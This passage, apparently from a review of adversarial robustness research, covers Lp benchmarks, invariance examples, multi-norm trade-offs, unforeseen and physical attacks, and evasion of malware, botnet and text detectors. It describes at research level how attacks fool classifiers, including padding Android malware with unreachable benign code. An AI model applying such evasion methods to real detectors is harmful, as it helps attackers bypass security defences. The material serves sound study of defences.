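- In a sensitivity adversarial example x\*, f(x\*) differs from f(x), although the true label is supposed to be unchanged.
- In an invariance adversarial example x\*, f(x\*) equals f(x), although O(x\*) is now a different valid label.

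Robust accuracy penalises sensitivity examples. It counts invariance examples as successes, because the classifier has kept the original label.

Jacobsen and colleagues give the simple example of a classifier that first turns every MNIST pixel fully black or white. Most pixels are already near one extreme, so this step removes small changes and gives the classifier high L∞ robustness. But it can also make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, and no later stage can tell them apart.

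An Lp ball of any radius either leaves out some harmless changes or includes a picture with a different true label. Let ε\*(x) be the size, in the Lp norm, of the smallest change that gives x a new true label. Some harmless changes, such as a shift, are larger than ε\*(x), so a classifier with a perfect score at a budget below ε\*(x) can still fail on them. If the budget is above ε\*(x), a classifier that is robust throughout the ball must mislabel the picture whose true label has changed.

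A perfect distance formula would place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a formula is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could keep one labelled picture per class and give each new picture the label of the nearest. So there is no easy way to find a perfect distance, but an imperfect one might still be much better than an Lp norm.

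Tramèr and colleagues picked 100 MNIST test digits at random. For each, they slightly rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training images of other digits, then chose a close match. In the L0 version, they copied only the groups of pixels that turned one digit into the other, and successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. In the L∞ version, they moved every pixel towards the matching digit by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

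Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The automatic attack succeeded on 55% of digits in L0. In L∞, it succeeded on 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while the handmade attacks succeeded on 26% and 88% at the same budgets. The people agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits.

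Tramèr and colleagues tested classifiers on the pictures whose human label had changed. The table compares three of the classifiers on these pictures and on the usual benchmark. Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces each pixel to black or white.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
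| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The samples are small, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attacks at 0.3 succeeded. Still, the zero for the adversarially trained network follows almost directly from its 92%, because a network that keeps its answer nearly everywhere in the ball will usually keep it after the digit has changed. The undefended network does better partly because its answers are easier to change, but it is still wrong on most of the pictures at 0.3.

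Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended one did. Training also did harm at budgets where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to pictures whose label changed at 0.3.

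A certified network had the same weakness. Its developers had proved that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic attacks within that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade attacks, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it counts the original label as correct even when people would give the changed picture a new one.

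Such networks can score well because few MNIST pictures lie between classes, and because some features predict the label without defining it. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8 in MNIST and barely changes under an attack, but it is not what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which a classifier using only such a feature has almost perfect robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, although a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the true label. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

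These results show that when the budget is too large, a classifier with higher robust accuracy can be worse. They are much weaker evidence about the main leaderboard, because the MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten times its budget of 8/255, and MNIST pictures are unusually simple. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on natural images in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet category. They also cite work in which changes of 32/255 turned one CIFAR-10 class into another. Two groups had already tried to train CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist changes that large. At 8/255, the known problem is that people also fail to label a minority of attacked pictures correctly, which is part of the reason Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling near 90%. Once scores approach that ceiling, organisers cannot keep the benchmark useful just by enlarging the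 budget, because more of the pictures in the ball would then have the wrong label.

### Robustness to one norm at the expense of another

Training for one ball can also leave a classifier vulnerable to changes in another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some data no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks.

Their data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a high probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. Each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the class, but their sum predicts it well.

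Suppose α is 2 and d is 10,000, so that η is 0.02. For the positive class, the weak features then add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is right about 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can lower the average sum to −200 by reducing every weak feature by 0.04, but can move the strong feature by only 0.04. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack, and one that relies on the weak features resists the L1 attack.

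A cleverer combination would not help, because if the L∞ attacker starts from the positive class and the L1 attacker from the negative class, their altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution. The classifier cannot distinguish the two classes, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Its error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts.

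Real pictures may not behave this way, so they measured the trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained separate networks on each type of attack and then single networks on two types at once. The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker may choose the more damaging type for each picture. The first column of numbers shows the best accuracy a single network could achieve if there were no trade-off. In the last column, the attacker may also mix the two types, for example by combining half the permitted rotation with half the permitted noise.

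| Data and attacks | Limit without a trade-off | One network trained on both | Same network, mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation or shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation or shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Training on both attacks lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, far less than in the mathematical example. The L∞ budget for the CIFAR-10 networks was 4/255, half the usual one. The mixed attacks did more damage when they combined noise with a rotation or shift, so a network that resists each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker uses them together.

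An MNIST network trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together had the worst result. Its robust accuracy was only about 50%, although networks trained on each attack separately resisted it well. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops L∞ attacks because most MNIST pixels are black and a small change cannot raise them above the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient attacks were of little use during training. The network seemed robust until Tramèr and Boneh tried gradient-free attacks.

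Later methods reduced these problems. Tramèr and Boneh had to run every type of attack on every training picture. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) introduces a form of training that takes less computation and covers all the types over time rather than all at once. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) adjusts the weight of each type during training and reports better robustness to several attacks than earlier methods. Neither contradicts the proof, which applies only to data of the kind Tramèr and Boneh constructed.

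Leaderboard scores for different norms cannot be combined. One network may lead in L∞ and another in L2, but an attacker who can choose the norm faces only one network. The relevant figure is the share of pictures that a single network classifies correctly under every permitted attack. This share cannot exceed the network's lowest individual score and may be well below it.

### Small error rates and nearby errors

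In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether ordinary errors might make adversarial examples unavoidable. They studied a task with simple geometry, in which a classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The spheres had up to thousands of dimensions, with 500 in the main experiments.

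They proved that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average L2 distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 in 100 limits the average distance to about 0.10. An error rate of 1 in a million only raises the limit to about 0.21. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart.

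The bound holds because almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is the pole. A classifier's errors would be as far as possible from the other points if they all lay in a cap around one pole. But even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, where most of the other points are.

One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. This supports the testbed argument for searching for errors deliberately rather than testing at random.

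Jacobsen and colleagues used the same spheres to show that such a search can also miss faults. Their classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates and was almost perfect on random points. If some of the length of a point on the outer sphere is shifted into the ignored coordinates, the classifier can wrongly place the point on the inner sphere. A point on the inner sphere can also be moved to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still places it on the inner sphere. An ordinary robustness test finds the first fault but passes every point on the inner sphere.

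If natural images obeyed the spheres bound, the only way to make a classifier much more robust in L2 would be to reduce its ordinary error rate, and a separate robustness leaderboard would add little. Gilmer and colleagues found evidence that MNIST does not obey the bound. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, so the data's geometry allows far more robustness than the network had. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, so errors placed at the far end of one of those directions can be far from most digits.

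Adversarial training gives more direct evidence, because on CIFAR-10 it has greatly raised robust accuracy without any gain in clean accuracy. For natural images, it is still unknown how far adversarial training can raise robust accuracy before ordinary errors become the limit.

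## Controlled experiments on images: whether Lp training protects against other attacks

Training an image classifier on Lp attacks usually gives it some protection against other kinds of attack, but much less than training on those attacks directly. Mathematics alone cannot determine how much protection carries over, so researchers have trained networks on one kind of attack and tested them on others. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used weaker networks than today's best.

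### Training on one attack and testing on eight

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark of unforeseen attacks, meaning attacks that the developer of a defence did not train on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built it from 100 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs. They trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack. Three were the familiar L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and five were of other kinds:

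- Elastic warps the picture by shifting its pixels in a smooth pattern.
- JPEG alters the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores a picture.
- Fog draws simulated fog over the picture.
- Snow does the same with snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the picture with a striped texture.

Each attack has settings, such as the brightness of the snowflakes, and uses gradients to find the ones that most mislead the network. In the tests, the attacker picks a wrong category at random and has 200 steps to make the network choose it. Causing one particular mistake is harder than causing any mistake, so all the networks appear somewhat more robust than they would if any mistake counted.

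Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues scored each network relative to what direct training can achieve. Let Acc(A, ε, M) be the accuracy of network M against attack A at strength ε, and let ATA(A, ε) be the best accuracy they reached by training a network on A itself. The score of M against A combines six strengths:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of Acc(A, ε, M) over the six strengths) / (sum of ATA(A, ε) over the six strengths).

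A score of 100 means the network resists the attack as well as networks trained on it. The broad score, which the paper calls mUAR, is the mean over the six attacks other than L∞ and L2. A network trained only on L∞ or L2 attacks has seen none of those six. Testing at several strengths matters because one L2-trained network seemed to resist weak Elastic attacks but failed against strong ones.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Score against L2 | Broad score |
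|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

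The L∞ score and the broad score rise together up to a budget of 4/255, but no longer do so beyond 8/255. The network trained at 16/255 has the best L∞ score in the table but a lower broad score than the network trained at 4/255, and at 32/255 the broad score falls to 31.8. Kang and colleagues think that networks trained at large budgets fit L∞ changes so closely that they lose robustness to other changes. An evaluator who ran only L∞ attacks would choose the 16/255 network without seeing its lower broad score.

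Still, even the network trained at 32/255 has more than twice the broad score of an ordinary one. An ordinary network scores 14.0, and training directly against the attacks would score about 100. The share of this 86-point gap that L∞ training closes is a rough measure of how much protection carries over. Training at 4/255 closes about a third of it, and training at 32/255 about a fifth. Against L∞ attacks themselves, training at 4/255 closes 70% of the gap.

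L2 training protected better against other attacks than L∞ training did. The L2 network with a budget of 4.7 nearly matched the L∞ network with a budget of 4/255 in clean accuracy and L∞ score, but its broad score was 4.5 points higher. The best L2 network closed about 43% of the gap and improved on ordinary training against every attack except Fog. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and raised the best broad score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

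These averages include two attacks that resemble the ones used in training. L1 is another Lp norm, and the JPEG attack puts an L∞ limit on frequency values instead of pixels. The averages may therefore overstate the protection against attacks unlike those used in training.

Methods without adversarial training gave less protection against other attacks. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary edits to each picture, raised a standard network's broad score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. Training on about a billion pictures raised another network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. Adversarial training with the smallest L∞ budget, 1/255, produced a score of 30.7 and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point, although the comparison is only rough because the networks had different training data.

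### More attacks and newer networks

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a revision of the paper under the same title, with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. The main test uses eight attacks. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remain from the earlier version, and the four additions overlay rings like wood grain, shift the colours in horizontal bands, scatter coloured polygons or turn parts of the picture into coarse blocks. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy against the eight attacks at a medium strength. A study checked that people could still recognise the pictures at that strength.

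The table gives ImageNet results for networks of different ages. ResNet-50 is an older standard design, ViT-base is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-V2 is more recent. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against L∞ at 4/255 | Average accuracy against the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
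| ResNet-50, L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

For ResNet-50, both kinds of Lp training improved accuracy against other attacks, and L2 training again helped more. But even the L2-trained network misclassified more than 85% of the attacked images. Among the L∞-trained ResNet-50s, average accuracy rose from 7.9% at a budget of 4/255 to 10.0% at 8/255. This does not contradict the earlier experiment, where accuracy began to fall only above 8/255, because the revision did not test budgets that large.

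The undefended ConvNeXt-V2 gets every picture wrong under L∞ attack, yet its average accuracy against the eight other attacks is almost twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks. The two were correlated across all their models, but the exceptions are large enough to make an L∞ score a poor substitute for testing other attacks. This result does not refute the claim that Lp robustness is necessary against an attacker who can reach every point in the ball, since that attacker still defeats ConvNeXt-V2 every time. The network is also far from secure against the other attacks, averaging 19.2% accuracy across the eight and scoring 0.0% against the JPEG attack.

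Models with similar average accuracy across attacks can have opposite weaknesses. ViT-base classifies 52.6% of images correctly under the JPEG attack and 8.1% under the polygon attack, while DINOv2 scores 14.3% and 46.2%. An attacker who can find out which network a system uses would choose the attack that works better against it.

Several changes to Lp training improved the averages. PixMix blends other patterns into the training pictures. Used alone, it scored only 15.0% on a CIFAR-10 version of the test, but adding it to L∞ training at 4/255 raised accuracy from 37.3% to 45.1% and improved clean accuracy. Another method, which replaces the Lp norm with a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, scored 26.2% on 100 ImageNet categories, against 22.6% for the best Lp training. Its score rose to 29.5% with the addition of the regulariser that Dai and colleagues derived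 from their 2022 bound, which penalises a network when its internal features vary a lot under attack.

### The average attack and the worst attack

Attackers can choose their attack, so for security a model's performance against the most damaging attack available matters more than its average performance. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured both by testing 16 published CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types include attacks in the three Lp norms, changes of colour, two kinds of warping, two kinds of JPEG attack and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity.

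For each attack P, they divided a model's accuracy, acc(P), by acc\*(P), the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack. The two scores are

average score = 100 × the mean of acc(P) / acc\*(P) over all 180 attacks,

worst-case score = 100 × the smallest value of acc(P) / acc\*(P).

The highest average score was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since acc\*(P) cannot exceed 100%, each of the 16 models was at most 3.3% accurate against at least one attack, while random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time. The ratio compares each model with a network that faced the same attack at the same strength, so the difficulty of the attacks does not explain the low scores.

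A model trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks had the best average. A model trained only on L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 scored nearly as well, at 65.44, though its training covered less than 3% of the attacks in the test. Narrow training can therefore give fairly broad average protection. Warping was the hardest type of attack to resist. The best score against Elastic attacks was 38.48, from a model trained only on L∞ attacks at 8/255, which means that it reached less than 40% of the accuracy that training directly on Elastic attacks gave.

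The three models with the best worst-case scores had clean accuracies of about 72%, lower than those of the other 13. The test set attack would therefore succeed against them after fewer than four tries on average.

In what is still the most extreme example, Gilmer and colleagues reduced a defended MNIST network's accuracy to 0% by changing the background. Their attack imitates someone trying to get an embarrassing photograph past an upload filter, who must keep the person recognisable but can change everything else. On photographs, an attacker might have to mark out the background by hand. The result covers one network on very simple images, so it cannot show how often such failures occur.

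### Glasses, stickers and patches

Warps and simulated snow are still digital changes to an image file. Attackers who can only reach a model through its camera usually change a small part of the scene as strongly as they like, whereas an L∞ attack changes every pixel slightly. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether Lp defences help against two well-known physical attacks, patterned glasses frames and stickers on stop signs.

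For the glasses attack, Wu and colleagues trained a face-recognition network to identify ten people from 300 to 500 photographs of each. Without an attack, it was right 98.94% of the time. The attacker could put any pattern on the frames, which covered 6.5% of the picture. The attacker also had full access to the network and up to 300 steps to optimise the pattern. Wu and colleagues tried L∞ training with budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. The best version, at 8/255, was right less than 40% of the time against strong attacks, and its accuracy without an attack fell below 70%.

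The sticker test used 40 pictures of stop signs. Most versions of L∞ training did little or no better than the undefended network. The best version, which raised the perturbation budget in stages to 16/255, was less than 50% accurate against the stronger attacks.

Randomised smoothing, the defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture, had an accuracy below 20% against even fairly weak glasses attacks, and often close to zero against strong ones. It did better against the stickers, with slightly more than 60%, which was clearly better than L∞ training. That figure is an average of five training runs because results on the signs varied between runs. The test used 40 signs, so each sign is worth 2.5 percentage points and small differences are unreliable.

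Poor training does not explain these failures, because the defences worked against the L∞ attacks they were built for. One face-recognition network, trained in stages up to 16/255, kept 73.62% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8/255 that reduced the undefended network to 0%. The glasses and stickers were a different kind of attack, and networks trained in stages did worse against the glasses than those trained directly at 8/255.

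Wu and colleagues then kept adversarial training but replaced the Lp ball with one small rectangle, which the attacker may place anywhere in the picture and fill with almost any pattern. To find the worst case, the attack slides a grey rectangle across the picture, keeps the position with the highest loss, and runs PGD inside the rectangle there. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a road sign. Training on them gave over 90% accuracy against the stop-sign stickers. Training with a faster version of the search, which tries only positions where the gradient is large, gave about 85%. The network still recognised every unaltered stop sign and about 95% of all road signs.

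The new training also protected much better against the glasses than either Lp defence did, even though glasses frames are not rectangles. It still worked against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker can stick on any object, when they covered 20% of a face picture, while the Lp defences already did badly at 10%.

This is good evidence for the testbed reading. Adversarial training, developed for Lp attacks, worked well once the training attacks shared the main features of the real ones, which cover a small area and can change its pixels almost without limit. A network's Lp score would not have predicted that success. The experiment is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods, since all three test attacks cover part of an object, as the rectangles do. In malware detection, by contrast, an earlier study by two of the same researchers found that Lp training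 could protect against realistic attacks.

Wu and colleagues simulated all the attacks by pasting the patterns into digital pictures, without printing or photographing them. A real attacker would also have to cope with changes in angle, light and print quality, so the same networks should be at least as accurate against printed versions. Most published sticker attacks had no effect in the tests on commercial cars, which suggests that the difference between simulated and printed attacks can be large.

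### Fog and noise without an attacker

Deployed systems also encounter fog, blur and dirty lenses that nobody designed to fool them. Random fog and snow had little effect on the networks that Kang and colleagues tested, but optimised versions caused confident mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues found that models that did well on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of random corruptions, also tended to do well against the team's attacks before optimisation. After optimisation, the pattern of results across models more closely resembled that for Lp attacks.

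Robustness to accidental damage and robustness to deliberate attack therefore need separate tests. RobustBench ranks networks separately on random corruptions, and Croce and colleagues warn that even the two kinds of robustness together may not represent all realistic threats. Lp training can also reduce accuracy on unmodified images. At 8/255, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 54.5%, a far larger drop than that of the best current networks on CIFAR-10.

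### Whether a higher leaderboard score brings broader protection

Kang and colleagues found that broad protection fell at large training budgets, but they varied the budget and kept the network design the same. RobustBench fixes the budget, and developers have raised scores by other means, such as larger networks and generated training images. The fall therefore does not show that progress on RobustBench is harmful. Experiments that vary those other factors are a better guide to the effects of that progress.

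Training on generated images seems to improve average protection across attacks. In the CIFAR-10 test by Kaufmann and colleagues, a network given L∞ training at 4/255 with 50 million generated images averaged 51.5%. Another network trained at the same budget without them averaged 37.3%, though its training may have differed in other ways. Dai and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using networks trained on changes limited by visual similarity. Adding one million generated images clearly raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

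Larger networks gave less consistent results. In the same series of experiments, the two smaller ResNets generally had higher average and worst-case scores than the two larger ones. Dai and colleagues found that larger networks did not always help after Lp training either. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because resistance to Elastic attacks declined. On ImageNet, a newer design did much better. With L∞ training at 4/255, ViT-base averaged 25.8% against the eight attacks, compared with 7.9% for ResNet-50. Undefended networks also improved greatly between these generations, so adversarial training cannot explain the whole difference.

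The most recent comparison, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), supports the distinction between average and worst case. Talluri tested ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list under several norms. Their average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 percentage points below their L∞ accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. L1 attacks lowered accuracy the most. The abstract wrongly describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, which the results section gives as 11.2. The gaps also depend on the budgets Talluri chose for each norm, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers.

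All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, and neither this comparison nor *MultiRobustBench* includes the network from Bartoldson and colleagues that led RobustBench in April 2026. That network was trained on generated images, which may give it better average protection than the older models, but its high L∞ score is no reason to expect it to withstand a warp or a sticker.

In the networks tested, how much protection carries over depends on the budget and the new attack. On ImageNet, L∞ training at 4/255 to 8/255 gave about a third of the average benefit of training directly against the new attack, and L2 training gave somewhat more. At 4/255, almost all of the protection carried over to L2 attacks. Much less carried over to warps, polygons, glasses and stickers. An attacker who could choose among the 180 attacks in *MultiRobustBench* could defeat every model in the benchmark almost every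 time.

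## Controlled experiments in malware, network and text classification

Training a security classifier on simple, unrealistic attacks can protect it fully, partly, or not at all against a realistic attack, depending on how closely the training attacks match what a real attacker can do. Researchers have tested this on text classifiers and on detectors of malware and hostile network traffic, where an altered input can differ greatly from anything an attacker could produce.

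### Feature vectors and the objects behind them

An image classifier reads pixel values directly, so anyone who can edit the file can produce any picture in the Lp ball. Most security classifiers read a feature vector, a list of numbers that software computes from a program or a record of network traffic. A feature-space attack changes these numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program or traffic from which the software computes them.

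Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under a criminal's remote control. The features include the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. In real traffic,

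total bytes = connections × bytes per connection.

A computer that opens 10 connections of 500 bytes each sends 5,000 bytes. A feature-space attack might lower the total to 4,800 without changing the other two numbers. The detector would accept these three values as input, but no traffic could produce them.

The formal account comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Let z be an object such as a program, and let φ be the function that computes its feature vector, x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. A problem-space attack looks for a series of edits T that turns z into a new program T(z) with the same effect. For most software, an attacker cannot run φ backwards to get from the desired features to a program, and φ has no gradient to follow. The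 edits also alter features that the attacker was not aiming at, since adding one function call may mean importing other code that the call needs. With η for these side effects, the new program has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that the edits have to meet:

- The attacker is able to make them. Some attackers can add code but cannot safely remove any.
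- The program still does what it did before.
- The program looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- The edits survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

For software, none of these conditions limits the size of δ.

Two theorems in the paper show how far the necessity claim applies outside images. The first assumes that the permitted feature changes include everything the attacker's edits can produce. A problem-space attack then exists only if a feature-space attack does, so a detector that resists all the permitted changes also resists every real attack. The second theorem shows that the reverse holds if the attacker can make any permitted change without side effects. Images meet this condition but programs usually do not, so a malware detector can fail in feature space even when no real attack would work. An Lp ball fails the first theorem's condition because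 a malware writer can keep adding harmless code until the features lie far outside the ball.

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its decision over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Their attack copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one and places it behind conditions that are always false, so it never runs. The attack had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but it evaded both detectors every time the code-copying tool ran without an error, often in under two minutes per app. Counting changed features therefore overestimated Sec-SVM's protection, because the attacker could make the extra changes with very little effort.

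Some researchers still measure malware attacks by the number of features changed. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), for example, defines the attacker's aim as evasion with the fewest changes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead develops a monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a program gains features. Adding any amount of harmless code cannot help an attacker evade such a detector, although earlier monotonic designs detected considerably less malware.

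### Tests on botnets, text and Windows malware

Training on realistic attacks is slow. In the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the realistic attack on Windows malware took 45 seconds to produce one example, while PGD altered a feature vector in 0.002 seconds. They therefore tested whether fast, unrealistic examples could replace the slow, realistic ones in training. For each task, they compared an undefended model with one trained on an unrealistic attack and one trained on a realistic attack. The table gives each model's accuracy under the realistic attack.

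| Task and data | Undefended | Trained on the unrealistic attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnets, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnets, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Text, AG News | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
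| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The botnet detectors were neural networks, and the unrealistic attack used on them was PGD with an L2 budget of 12. Training against this attack is the same kind of training that earns high scores on image benchmarks. None of the PGD examples obeyed the known constraints on traffic, yet training on them gave complete protection against FENCE, an attack that adjusts related features together so that its examples always obey those constraints. The paper's closing discussion gives the best result as 99.70% instead of 100%, a negligible difference.

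This is the study's most favourable result for Lp training, but it has limits. FENCE works on feature vectors, and nobody sent altered traffic across a network. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. It ranked a random botnet sample above a random normal one only 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the text experiment, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms, so that "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes single characters and produces "pKorly executed comedy". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful character edits but only 7.31% of the word substitutions. Training on character edits helped less than training on word substitutions on all three datasets, and training for up to four times as long did not close the gap. These results show that training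 on an easier substitute can bring only part of the benefit. They are not evidence for or against Lp training, because DeepWordBug, unlike an Lp attack, edits real text and has no budget measured by a norm.

The malware detector was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. AIMED, the realistic attack, edits a Windows program over many generations, keeps the promising variants and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. Training on PGD examples raised accuracy against AIMED by 0.58 percentage points. Training on examples from two other feature-space attacks lowered accuracy slightly, although one of those attacks obeyed the known constraints on the features. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

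The malware experiment is a weaker test of Lp training than the botnet one. A random forest has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues generated the PGD examples on a separate neural network. They also added a single batch of examples and retrained, whereas adversarial training keeps generating new examples against the current model. Using a single batch cannot fully explain the result, because retraining in the same way on AIMED's own examples raised accuracy to 95.24%.

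### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why the results differ so much, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks make to the same inputs. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measured size by

aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, xₙ),

where D is straight-line distance, x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and xₙ is the nearest correctly classified example of the class that the attacker wants to imitate. For text, they calculated both measures from the model's internal features. In the malware row, the unrealistic attack is PGD.

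| Task and data | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnets, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnets, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Text, offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The study concluded that unrealistic examples help when they move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. The malware result fits this well, since the realistic attack, AIMED, moved programs about 2,000 times as far as the unrealistic one, PGD, and in a different direction.

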